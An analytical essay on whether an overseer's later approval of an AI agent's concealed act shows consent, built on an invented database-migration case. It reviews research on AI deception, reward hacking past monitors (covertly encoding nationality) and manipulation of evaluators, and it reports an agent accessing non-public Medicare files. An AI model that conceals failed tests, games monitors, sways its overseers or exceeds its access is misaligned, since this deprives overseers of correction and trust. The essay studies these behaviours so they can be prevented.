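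The sunk cost effect doesn't depend on dissonance theory either. Arkes and Blumer thought dissonance added little to their account, partly because investors rarely come to like a failing investment. People keep it because they don't want to seem wasteful. A manager might therefore keep a database she has never learned to like, whereas a manager who has adjusted to an irreversible migration may sincerely like it. Only the second manager is likely to tell a reviewer that the migration was a good idea.

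### Being glad without having been right

Even an unbiased manager can be glad of something she should have refused. Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It"* (2009) examines the tempting inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". A girl who has a child at 14, despite good reasons to wait, may years later love the child and be glad that she didn't wait. Her gladness is reasonable, because this child would never have existed if she had waited. But it doesn't show that she decided well, because it depends on a love that she did not yet have and that could not have been a reason for her at the time.

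In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace similarly argues that if we affirm something wholeheartedly, we are committed to affirming the things it depended on. The mother therefore cannot wish, all things considered, that she had waited, but Wallace thinks she can still recognise that her decision was unjustified.

If this is correct, a company could remove every bias from the manager's judgment and still be misled by asking whether she is glad. She could be calm, well informed and reasonably glad now, even though she would reasonably have refused if asked beforehand.

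However, the argument depends on attachment to something irreplaceable, and a database, unlike a child, can be replaced. If the manager had postponed, the company would have moved to the same database a little later. She can therefore value it without being committed to affirming the migration that evening, let alone the agent's lie. In version A, she is glad of the $30,000 saved, which is a good outcome rather than an attachment, and the danger there is ordinary outcome bias.

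Some decisions in organisations create things that nobody could have had otherwise. An agent might conceal a candidate's failed background check to get her hired, and five years later the manager might regard her as a friend and the best engineer on the team. Or a company might open an office because an agent concealed a risk, and employees might since have married and raised families in that town. The manager can reasonably be glad of such things. But she approves actions on the company's behalf, and her friendship does not show that the company should have taken the risk. Her attachments carry more weight when she speaks for herself than when she speaks as an overseer.

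Even if the database can be replaced, when the manager says that she would have approved the migration, a reviewer can ask for her reasons and check whether each one was available that evening. Faster search was an available reason if the supplier had already shown her the database's speed. If she says that her team has built everything around it, that is a good reason to keep the database, but it doesn't support her claim that she would have authorised the migration, because the team did that work afterwards. Even the speed is limited evidence that she would have approved the migration that evening, because it would be just as good a reason to move a week later with a working backup.

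### Anger at the lie

Sunk costs and attachment make later approval more likely. Anger makes it less likely and can produce a false repudiation, as in the version of the case with a 5% risk. Telling the manager that the risk was worth taking may not help, because she is objecting to how the agent treated her.

She may also doubt the 5% figure, which she would have trusted from an honest agent. That doubt is reasonable, and it can make her refuse even if she is calm. Before she is asked, someone other than the agent should verify the figure from the logs and show her how they did it.

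The lie can also be evidence of what the manager would have decided if fully informed. An agent that wants its action to go ahead has more reason to hide a fact if it expects the truth to lead to a refusal. Suppose, with invented figures, that fully informed overseers would approve half of all requests, and that the agent conceals something in 40% of the cases where they would refuse and 10% of the cases where they would approve. Overseers would then have refused 80% of the requests where it concealed something (0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10)). So the manager may be right to think, "It wouldn't have hidden this if it thought I'd say yes." The strength of this evidence depends on how well the agent predicts her decisions. If an agent conceals failed tests out of habit, whatever the risk, the concealment is no evidence of what she would have decided.

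There is a little evidence on how dishonesty and sunk costs interact. *Honesty and fairness reduce the sunk-cost effect* found that past investments influenced people less when continuing would be dishonest and unfair. An overseer may therefore find it easier to give up a result that she thinks would be wrong to keep. However, the people in that study were considering their own dishonesty, whereas the manager was deceived, and keeping a working database does not deceive anybody. Her resentment might offset some of the influence of the $60,000 spent on training, but there is no reason to expect the two to balance, and even if they did, a verdict produced by two opposing pressures would not be reliable.

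In version B, undoing the migration in anger would also leave the company $40,000 worse off than keeping it, and the agent would bear none of the cost. It would be sensible to let the manager record her complaint first, and to promise that the company will deal with it whatever she says next. She could then say, without seeming to excuse the lie, that she would have approved the migration. This might not remove her anger, but it gives her another way to express it.

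### Asking before and after the point of no return

The best time to ask the manager for ratification is while her options are still close to the original ones. Suppose the company discovers the failed backup test ten minutes after the migration starts, when nothing has gone wrong and the full 10% risk still lies ahead. Stopping costs $1,000 plus the $30,000 for a postponement. Continuing has an expected loss of $50,000, so she stops the migration.

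This decision is good evidence that she would have refused, because she faces almost the same choice now as she would have at the start. She would have gone ahead then at any risk below 6%, and she continues now at any risk below ($30,000 + $1,000) / $500,000, or 6.2%. The two decisions differ only if the risk is between 6% and 6.2%. That range widens as stopping becomes more expensive.

| Cost of stopping | She continues if the risk is below | Decision at a 10% risk |
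|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6% | Stop |
| $1,000 | 6.2% | Stop |
| $15,000 | 9% | Stop |
| $25,000 | 11% | Continue |

A manager who would have refused to approve the migration beforehand lets it continue because stopping it would now cost $25,000, and she is right to do so. If the company records that cost alongside her decision, it can work out how far the decision differs from the one she would have made beforehand, and avoid mistaking it for authorisation.

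Asking early has other advantages. She does not know how the migration will turn out, so the result cannot bias her. The company has had little time to spend money on the new database, and she has had little time to become attached to it. Her answer can still affect what happens, which gives her a reason to think carefully and returns some of the control the agent took from her. The main disadvantage is that she has only just learned of the lie. If the research on restrictions is a guide, people also resist most while they think they can still change something. Where a pause would do little harm, the company can stop the migration for an hour and check the facts before asking her.

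After the point of no return, her answer to the hypothetical test can no longer affect the migration, and her decision to keep the database mostly reflects what it would cost to remove. Anyone who expects a refusal can therefore benefit from delaying disclosure. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement found out. By the time opponents challenged the licence, he said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but his plan could work even on clear-headed opponents. Finishing a nearly complete plant costs less than building a new one, so they might decide to finish a plant that they would never have allowed anyone to start.

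A company can give a manager more time to reject an action by making it easier to reverse. The agent could copy the customer records and leave the old database running for a week while someone checks the agent's account of the backup test against the logs. If the check reveals a lie that week, the manager can still easily return to the old database. If the lie comes to light six months later, she can decide only what to do with the database she has. The company will then need other evidence of what she would have authorised, such as what she did about earlier migrations with failed backup tests.

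## Whether the agent can distort the later judgment

By the time the manager hears about the failed test, she knows how the migration turned out but has fewer options than she had at the start. On the evening of the request, she had to predict how the migration would go, and everything she knew about the backup came from the agent. A week later she can check whether the customer records are intact. The best argument for asking her later is that an agent can describe a backup test misleadingly in one sentence, but would find it much harder to fake a working database.

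Developers face the same choice when they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a system's outputs, and training makes the system produce more of the kinds they prefer. People who rate advice immediately are partly rating the results they expect, so a system can earn good ratings for bad advice by raising their expectations. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters what happened next before asking for a rating.

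### The user's forecast and the actual result

The proposal depends on distinguishing two ways to value a conversation. The foresight value is the benefit the user expects, averaged over her beliefs about the world when the conversation ends. The hindsight value averages the benefit over a separate simulator's predictions instead. In both cases she acts on what the system told her, so a lie can still lead her to do something foolish. But under hindsight value, the lie doesn't affect the value assigned to the result, provided the simulator never sees the conversation.

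In the migration, the manager believes that the backup works, so going ahead looks $30,000 better than postponing. A simulation that includes the 10% risk shows going ahead to be $20,000 worse. The agent's concealment changes the manager's estimate by $50,000 but doesn't affect the simulation's. The simulation could still be wrong for other reasons. If it used a risk of 3%, for example, migrating would come out $15,000 ahead, but the agent's words would not have caused that error.

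Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings approach the ideal as raters see further ahead. Suppose the benefit at each step can vary by 1, and each step counts 10% less than the one before. A rater who ignores everything after 10 steps can misjudge the difference between two courses of action by up to 3.1. If the cutoff is 50 steps, the error is less than 0.05. The proof assumes that the rater's preferences stay fixed, so waiting can only add information, but six months of getting used to a new database can change what a manager prefers.

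### The shopping experiments

In the main experiment, a chatbot helped customers choose among three products, such as televisions. The chatbot could see every feature and price, while customers had to ask about the features and sometimes the prices. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. A large language model played the customers and simulated what they learned after buying. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations and used 10,000 of them to train small open models. They repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

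They scored each customer's result separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If a customer needs 8K resolution and two televisions have it, paying $1,860 for one when the other costs $1,438 scores about 0.77.

One version of the chatbot learned from immediate ratings. Its customers' average satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average utility was −0.71, so on average they would have done better to leave the shop. A second version learned from ratings that customers gave after finding out whether their purchase met the requirement. Satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately, utility was still positive at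 0.12.

The researchers then recruited 200 people, and each dealt with one of the two kinds of chatbot. After choosing, participants rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **First rating (1 to 5)** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
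| **Rating after the result** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **Utility** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate** | 64% | 23% |

Anyone relying on the first ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how well the customer had done. The study took only about five minutes per person, and participants shopped for something the researchers had told them they needed. Even so, it is good evidence that a later judgment can be much more informative than one made on the spot.

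The chatbot still withheld information after hindsight training. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. Learning afterwards that the racks were adjustable would not have revealed the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, in which customers learn only about the product they bought. An overseer who checks the results of an agent's chosen action likewise does not learn about the alternatives the agent left out.

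### Satisfied customers and consenting overseers

The experiment measured satisfaction, utility and regret, but not whether customers would have bought the product had they known what the chatbot was hiding. Nobody separately told buyers what it had hidden. The results therefore show that hindsight improves advice, but not that someone's later approval of a concealed act reveals whether they would have approved it beforehand.

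The shop setting also made later judgment easier, because the lie and the bad result went together. A customer who believed a false claim that a television had 8K resolution soon owned a television without it. But the failed backup test leads to a visible loss only one time in ten, so the result usually doesn't show what the agent did.

Averaging over many outcomes would help only if the rating scale reflected the size of the losses. Suppose the manager gives a successful migration five stars, a disaster one star and an honest postponement four. A migration with a 10% risk of disaster then averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 stars, more than the four for postponing, even though it is $20,000 worse on average in money. Training on these ratings would favour the concealed gamble, because one star cannot reflect the size of a $500,000 loss, whereas a score in dollars could.

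### How concealment earns a reward

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of why hidden information creates an incentive to deceive. In its model, the evaluator sees only part of what happens, forms beliefs about the rest, and prefers whatever seems best given those beliefs. Training then favours the agent whose conduct looks best to the evaluator, even if another agent does better.

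Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. When the log shows no errors, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent left a program alone or tried to install it, failed and hid the failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that she scores a program left alone as 0, an openly reported failure as −2 and a hidden failure as −5. If she sees no errors and thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, she gives an average score of −0.5, so an agent that has failed scores higher by hiding it. Reporting the failure scores higher only if she puts that chance above 40%. Lang and colleagues found a threshold of this kind in their own example, and simulated training matched it.

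An evaluator who distrusts silence may also lead the agent to produce long logs that she would rather not read. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who could describe the week's work in 15 minutes but uses the whole hour, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The researchers call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underrating it. They call the opposite fault deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better by making her overestimate it. They prove that if an agent learns the conduct that looks best to the evaluator, and that conduct is not actually the best, the agent must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

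A disclosure after the fact can also have both faults. The agent might leave out the 10% risk, or it might send the manager forty pages of backup logs that mention the risk on page 31.

Lang and colleagues assume that the agent cannot write the evaluator's observations itself. They set aside cases such as an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely tells her that they are growing. Those cases matter here because outcomes are harder to fake only if someone other than the agent reports them. In the shopping experiment, customers learned what they had bought from a simulator. If the manager relies on the agent's own summary to learn whether the records are intact, she gains little by waiting.

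### Training on approval given in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) recommends rewarding agents for approval that people give without seeing the results. The paper aims to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Some hacks take several steps, and an early step can weaken the check that the agent will face later.

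Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the rewards expected to follow from it. The paper's method replaces those later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without observing what the action led to. The agent maximises *r*<sub>I</sub> + *r*<sub>A</sub>, where *r*<sub>I</sub> is the immediate reward and *r*<sub>A</sub> is the overseer's estimate. It can still learn long plans, but training encourages only actions whose purpose the overseer can see.

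In one test, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without nationality, yet it almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality indirectly in the rewritten text and use it when making the decision. With the new method, its score was roughly the best possible without nationality.

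The researchers then changed the source of approval for the rewritten text. A fixed copy of a decision-maker finished each application, and the quality of its decision became the approval. The model started conveying nationality again, because it could now get more approval by using the rewritten text to influence the decision.

Ratification is also approval that depends on the outcome. If a company rewards its agent when the manager ratifies, the agent can earn that reward through anything it does between the migration and her answer that makes her more likely to ratify, including steps she would never have approved individually. Farquhar and colleagues reply to Liang and colleagues on this point. They accept that hindsight is meant to address flattery, a one-step fault, but for future systems that far exceed human abilities they consider it safer to combine foresight with other methods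 against one-step faults.

That reply does not solve the migration case. The agent deceived the manager in one step, by saying that it had tested the backup, and she approved in advance because of that claim. Training on her approval would have rewarded the deception immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves an agent with an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its actions, and that it does not stop one-step hacks. The method may also reduce performance, since agents will not learn good strategies that people fail to understand, and they do not recommend it for current systems.

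A manager who approves an act in advance may be relying on false information about it. A company could reduce this danger by having someone other than the agent check the backup test before she decides. If she approves the act afterwards instead, the agent may influence her judgment in the meantime. This is harder to prevent, because an agent that works with her every day has many chances to do so.

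### Changing the person who judges

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can alter the preferences by which people judge them. In its opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than urging her to eat vegetables. It therefore soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. If someone asks her then, she sincerely approves, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

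The assistant needs only to reassure her to get the same sincere approval that brainwashing would produce by bypassing her reasoning. The migration agent could also rely on reassurance. It might send the manager accurate weekly notes about how much faster searches have become and never mention the two hours the database was down. After six months of these notes, she might forgive the failed test more readily than she would have on the first day, even if someone else wrote a complete disclosure.

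The researchers compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count. One rule judges everything by the person's final preferences, which is appealing because people often understand their interests better in retrospect. But the researchers call it a "carte blanche for influence incentives" because it ignores what the person thought before the system influenced them. In another of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Each showing is worth −100 under his original preferences and +100 under his altered ones. If his final preferences decide, converting him is the best policy even when the system looks only one step ahead.

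Ratification resembles that rule, and the hypothetical test resembles judging by initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues criticise judging by initial preferences as well. A therapy chatbot that always served a user's first wishes might encourage unhealthy thoughts that the user would otherwise have outgrown. Or suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates poetry once he starts. An assistant that follows his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

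These are good objections to letting a person's first preferences govern an assistant for years, but they have less force against the hypothetical test. The test uses the manager's earlier preferences only to judge whether the agent had her authority for one decision on one evening, and she remains free to decide differently about the next migration.

All eight rules have faults. The most cautious rule permits influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the system doing nothing, and in some examples the only policy it allows is doing nothing. The analysis is mathematical and the examples are deliberately simple, so they show what training could reward, but not how often deployed agents change anyone's mind.

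### What expected forgiveness rewards

An agent that tells the manager about the failed test will get a refusal. If it conceals the test and the migration succeeds, she may forgive it. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for a migration that she approves or ratifies, 0 for a postponement, and loses *c* points for one that she repudiates. Suppose also that she ratifies every success and repudiates every failure. Honesty then earns 0, and concealment earns

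0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × *c*.

The agent benefits from concealment unless *c* is at least 9. If the company penalizes a repudiation by as much as it rewards a ratification (*c* = 1), the agent gets an average of 0.8 points for hiding the test. The agent does not need to predict her forgiveness or understand what forgiveness is. If training repeatedly rewards concealment that turns out well, the agent will conceal more often.

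The same calculation shows why the agent benefits from influencing the manager. At *c* = 9, concealment only breaks even. But if the agent's weekly notes lead her to ratify half the failures as well, its average rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9) = 0.5 points, so the penalty is no longer large enough to remove the benefit of concealment.

Raising *c* is a poor remedy. It punishes the agent for bad luck, and it makes the agent's score depend even more on what the manager says after a failure, which is when influencing her is most valuable. The company could instead deduct points for the concealment itself, whatever the outcome and whether or not she ratifies. If *c* = 1 and a reviewer discovers half of all concealments, a deduction of more than 1.6 points would remove the 0.8-point advantage of concealment. The manager could then ratify a successful migration without teaching the agent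 that hiding the test had worked.

The deduction creates a further difficulty if the reviewer learns of concealments mainly from the agent, because an agent that loses 1.6 points whenever it admits one has a reason to stay silent. The deduction should therefore depend on evidence that someone else collects, and the company could reduce it for an agent that promptly reports its own concealment. The company must not waive it entirely, or an agent could hide the test to get approval, confess once the migration has succeeded, and keep the full point.

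### Getting the agent to own up

In law, ratification depends on knowledge of the material facts, but the agent may be the only one who knows where to find them. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, more willing to answer honestly when questioned. They used 385 school-level questions, each with one correct and one false answer, to make 770 short conversations in which the model answered a question and the user asked whether the answer was true. Training on these conversations taught the model to admit when its answer was false.

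The researchers then tested whether this carried over to something more serious. They gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns, each with an ordinary goal and another it had been instructed to keep secret. In one task it had to book flights for visitors to a conference while secretly using only one airline, even though that airline was far more expensive. The researchers asked the model about its objectives after these tasks and after others with no secret goal.

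They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the questions uncovered with the share of confessions that were correct. The trained model averaged 0.98 out of a possible 1, while the untrained model, which always denied having a secret goal, scored 0. The trained model falsely confessed in no more than 1% of cases.

The researchers tested equal numbers of runs with and without a secret goal, but concealment would probably be rarer in an office. Suppose only 2% of an agent's runs conceal something, and questioning produces a confession in 97% of those runs and a false confession in 1% of the rest. Then only about 66% of confessions would be genuine (0.0194 / (0.0194 + 0.0098)). A reviewer would have to check each confession against the logs before telling an overseer that the agent had deceived her.

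A manager who knows only that an agent has hidden something also knows much less than one who knows what it hid. The researchers divided each secret goal into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least five of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained model revealed none. At the low end, with about one detail in three disclosed, a manager might learn that the backup test had failed, but not that the agent knew it or that the risk was 10%.

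The reviewer's choice of questions also matters. The most effective interrogations started with a multiple-choice question and became more open, while starting with open questions led to more denials. Questions about whether the model had done anything harmful worked worst. When Li and colleagues gave the model an innocent cover story to offer if it let something slip, the share of true details it revealed stayed the same in three of four tasks. They also left the working agent unchanged and had the trained model answer questions about the agent's record. This was less effective and no longer withstood the cover stories, but it still worked far better than no training.

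This approach has substantial limits. The secret goals came from written instructions, and the researchers warn that goals a model acquires through training might be harder to draw out, especially if training had strongly rewarded it for hiding them. A model can report only what it can put into words. The self-report training did not stop GPT-4.1 from pursuing its secret goals or make it easier for a monitor to catch, so a confession still comes after the act.

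The migration agent presents a different problem. It is trying to complete the migration the manager asked for, so it could truthfully deny having a hidden goal. It could also truthfully say its earlier statement was correct, since it did test the backup. A reviewer would need to ask something like "What did you know that might have changed the manager's decision?" To answer, the agent would have to judge what mattered to her, which is harder than admitting a wrong answer to a school question.

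OpenAI published its own work on model confessions in December 2025. However well such training works, a company needs a way to check a confession that does not depend on the agent's honesty. One candidate is the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but in September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Reviewers therefore depend more on records that the agent does not write, such as the backup software's output.

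### The Medicare files

Even a complete disclosure can come too late to leave anyone much choice. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government in September. The delay does not show that the agent concealed anything, since disclosure can also be late because nobody has looked or because those who know take time to tell those affected.

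The two delays have different remedies. Between June and August, OpenAI did not know about the access, so it could not have asked anyone to ratify it. Better monitoring would have shortened that delay. From August onwards, OpenAI knew about the access but the government did not. Closer monitoring of the agent cannot shorten this second delay, which depends on how quickly the company passes on what it has found.

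By September, the government could decide only how to respond, so even calm approval would have shown very little about whether it would have granted access in June. Keeping an old database running for a week would not help with a delay of months.

The case also shows that the organisation running an agent may not be the one whose approval matters. OpenAI could decide what its agent was allowed to attempt, but it could not give permission on the Australian government's behalf, before or after the fact. The migration manager cannot waive her customers' claims either. If the agent had exposed their records, they would not know while she decided whether she objected.

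## What happened when patients and research subjects were asked afterwards

The customers in the migration have no say in it and hear about it only afterwards, if at all. Patients whom doctors enrol in research while they are unconscious are in a similar position, as are people whom a hospital detains or a psychologist deceives. Researchers have later asked many of these patients and subjects for their views, and the answers are the closest thing to field evidence on ratification.

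### Trials that enrol patients first

About 90% of patients entering intensive care cannot give informed consent, according to *Enhancing communication with bereaved relatives about emergency and critical care trials (ENHANCE)* (2026). If the treatment under study can wait, researchers ask a relative or an independent professional to decide. If it can't, they may enrol the patient immediately and seek consent later (deferred consent).

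*Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* (2026) covers two studies of patients in critical condition, often after a cardiac arrest, an assault or a car crash. The researchers needed to scan these patients at once, so they did not ask permission first, even when a relative was at the bedside. Within seven days they sought consent from the patients or, if the patients had not recovered enough, from someone entitled to decide for them. Of 291 eligible patients, 252 stayed in with consent, and five families refused. An ethics board waived consent for the other 34. The researchers could request a waiver when repeated attempts to reach a decision-maker had failed.

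So 98% of those who gave an answer said yes (252 of 257). The 34 cases without an answer were not a random sample, because about a third of the patients died in hospital and the researchers were more likely to obtain consent for those who survived. But even if all 34 had been refusals, the consent rate would still have been 87%.

Researchers seeking deferred consent usually ask whether the patient can stay in the study and whether they may use the data. They are asking whether the person now approves of letting the enrolment stand. By then the scan is over and a refusal cannot undo it, so a relative who would have said no before the scan has less reason to object. The 98% figure therefore doesn't show how many would have agreed beforehand.

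An Australian study came closer to testing what people would have decided beforehand. *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research* reports that 95.6% of participants said they would have agreed to take part if asked before enrolment. However, the study was low-risk and only observed patients, and there was no earlier record to check against the answers they gave afterwards.

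The same review describes a survey of 240 patients about an imaginary low-risk trial. If they were in a coma and nobody was available to decide for them, 77% preferred deferred consent to no consent at all. If a decision-maker was available, 76% wanted the researchers to ask that person first. Their support for deferred consent therefore depended largely on nobody being available to ask beforehand. The migration agent could have asked first, because the manager was in the conversation.

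### Survivors and the bereaved

People whose relative died after being enrolled in a trial might judge the enrolment more harshly than people who recovered, but few studies can test this. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (2026) followed up a trial in which some cardiac arrest patients received ordinary resuscitation and others were connected to a machine that circulates and oxygenates the blood. The researchers sent out 38 questionnaires and got back 32, from nine survivors, nine of their relatives and 14 relatives of patients who had died. About 81% supported deferred consent or similar procedures, and the survivors' and non-survivors' groups did not differ significantly.

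With so few people, that is weak evidence that the groups agree. If 16 of the 18 people on the survivors' side had been supportive and only 10 of the 14 bereaved relatives, the 17-percentage-point gap would still not have been statistically significant. The researchers also recruited most of these people from among those who had already signed a consent form for follow-up research, so anyone angry enough to refuse that form never received the questionnaire. However, they did contact some relatives for whom consent had been waived, through family doctors.

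For *What Parents of Children Who Have Received Emergency Care Think about Deferring* (2012), Gamble, Nadel and colleagues wrote to 220 families in a British meningitis charity whose children had been seriously ill. Bereaved families replied about as often as the others (19 of 63, or 30%, compared with 49 of 157, or 31%). The parents who replied generally accepted deferred consent, though they saw the death of a child as an especially difficult situation. But more than two-thirds of each group did not reply, and the survey asked about a proposed trial, so these parents were not ratifying research that had already been done on their children.

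### Children's emergency research in the UK

Researchers in the UK have been able to use deferred consent in children's trials since 2008. The child must need urgent treatment, the trial must require urgent action, getting consent first must not be reasonably practicable, and an ethics committee must have approved the procedure. CATCH, one of the first large trials to use deferred consent, compared three types of central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein. The trial ran in 14 children's intensive care units in England and Wales and included 1,859 children, 73% of them emergency admissions. *Deferred Consent for Randomized Controlled Trials in Emergency Care Settings* (Harron, Woolfall and colleagues, 2015) examined consent in the trial.

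Woolfall, Frith and colleagues (2015), in *How parents and practitioners experience research without prior consent*, then studied the views of CATCH parents and staff. They heard from 275 parents and sought out some who had declined consent, but there were few because so many had consented. Bereaved parents were also hard to find because few children had died. A high consent rate is reassuring about the parents who consented, but it gives researchers little chance to learn why others refuse.

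More recent research focuses more on when and how to ask. In *Developing an adaptive paediatric intensive care unit platform trial with key stakeholders* (2025), researchers designing a trial explained deferred consent to parents, young people and hospital staff. All but two young people accepted it for urgent cases, provided that staff told parents as soon as the life-threatening situation had passed. Some parents remembered being in shock when their child was admitted, and wanted staff to check first that a parent was ready to take in the information.

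A manager who has just heard that her agent lied may need the same consideration. That is another reason to pause a migration before asking her, if pausing is safe.

*Protocol for a Group-Sequential Two-Stratum Multicenter Open-Label Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) sets out in advance how BACHb, a trial of breathing support for infants with a lung infection, will handle parents who don't reply to a request for consent. The researchers usually ask for written consent within 24 to 48 hours. If they miss the parents before the child goes home, they telephone and then write. Four weeks later they contact the parents again and explain that, without a reply, they will keep de-identified data from the child's routine care. It would be a mistake to count parents who don't reply as having approved.

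### How refusals can distort a trial

The BACHb researchers have a good reason to keep the data of families who don't answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 children receive a new treatment and 500 the standard one, and that 100 die in each group, so the new treatment makes no difference. But 50 of the bereaved families in the new-treatment group refuse to let the researchers use their data, perhaps because they suspect the experiment killed their child. In the other group, only ten refuse.

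If every other family agrees, the data show 50 deaths among 450 children on the new treatment (11%) and 90 among 490 on the standard one (18%), so the new treatment appears to save lives even though it is useless. If 50 bereaved families in each group had refused, the comparison would have been fair, but both treatments would have looked safer than they were.

Deaths can distort a trial's results in a similar way, even if nobody refuses consent. *Enhancing communication with bereaved relatives about emergency and critical care trials (ENHANCE)* cites a sepsis trial in which 11% of patients died before the investigators sought consent. Leaving those patients out would remove many of the worst results. An ethics board can prevent this by waiving consent, as one did for the 34 scan patients, but then bereaved relatives may never learn that the patient was in a trial.

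### The "thank you" theory

In 1975 Alan Stone, a Harvard professor of law and psychiatry, proposed a "Thank You Theory" to justify some involuntary psychiatric admissions. Peele (1976), in *Mental Health and Law*, a review of Stone's book of the same name, explains that the question is whether a former patient, once rational again, would thank the psychiatrist for detaining and treating him against his will. Stone thought this justification required, among other things, some assurance that the treatment would work.

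The thank-you theory doesn't require anyone to say thank you. Its test, as quoted by another reviewer, Robitscher, is whether a reasonable man with the patient's illness would give up some freedom in that institution for treatment with a known range of results. Because the test substitutes a hypothetical reasonable person for the patient, Dworkin's warning about disguised disputes over values applies to it.

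Other researchers took the idea more literally and interviewed patients, but their early studies were easy to misread. One team interviewed 75 detained patients, selected the 35 who objected most strongly, and found them more favourable when interviewed again before discharge. Some or all of that change may have been regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme opinions to give less extreme answers the second time, whatever happens in between. A company that re-interviewed only the overseers who objected most strongly would probably see a similar change.

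### Patients who changed their minds

Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed both voluntary and involuntary patients at two American psychiatric hospitals. Within two days of admission, they asked 433 patients, "Do you believe that you need to be in a hospital?" Some weeks after discharge, they reached 270 of these patients (62%) and asked again about the need for hospitalization.

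| | Later said they had needed it | Later said they had not |
|---|---|---|
| **Said at admission that they needed hospital** | 189 | 9 |
| **Said at admission that they did not** | 33 | 31 |

Of the 64 patients who had denied needing hospital, 33 (52%) later believed they had needed it. Only 5% changed in the other direction. The researchers considered whether former patients were in a better mood and more positive about everything, but the patients' ratings of how fairly and how forcibly they had been admitted did not improve.

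These data are rare because the same people answered before and after. Of the patients who had originally said they needed hospital, 95% still said so afterwards, but 52% of those who had denied it also said afterwards that they had needed it. If overseers behaved like these patients, and half of them would have approved an act beforehand, an overseer's ratification would raise the probability that they would have approved it beforehand only from 50% to about 65%.

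Neither interview included a question about consent, though. A person can think he doesn't need to be in hospital and still agree to go, and 41% of those who denied needing it had entered voluntarily. The patients also gave their first answers after admission, while they were ill, and may later have understood their condition better. Some may have been unsure all along and found it easier to say so when nobody was pressing them.

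Among patients who had denied needing to be in hospital, 44% of those who felt coerced later changed their minds, compared with 72% of the others. Whether patients felt deceived during the admission made no significant difference, but with only 64 people to study, the researchers could easily have missed one. They found little sign of gratitude. Even patients who now thought they had needed to be in hospital resented how they got there, and the researchers doubted that "thank you" was the right name for the theory.

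Other studies also distinguish between these attitudes. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of detained patients in South Africa recognised at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been admitted. Some of the patients Katsakou describes believed they had needed urgent treatment but thought a shorter voluntary stay, or help in the community, might have been enough. Like the sisters in the hotel case, they accepted the general idea but objected to the terms.

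### Eleven countries and many missing patients

The largest study of this kind covered detained patients in 11 European countries between 2003 and 2005. Researchers asked, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and the researchers counted any score above 5 as "right".

| Share who said the admission was right | After one month | After three months |
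|---|---|---|
| **Italy** | 71% | 86% |
| **Germany** | 64% | 70% |
| **England** | 47% | 54% |
| **Lithuania** | 39% | 51% |
| **Sweden** | 58% | 46% |
| **All 11 countries** | 55% | 63% |

The question is about patients' present views, so a patient could answer yes because the treatment worked, even if he would have refused it beforehand. The result also depends on the cut-off, since the 37% counted as thinking the admission wrong after three months include the 11% who chose the exact midpoint.

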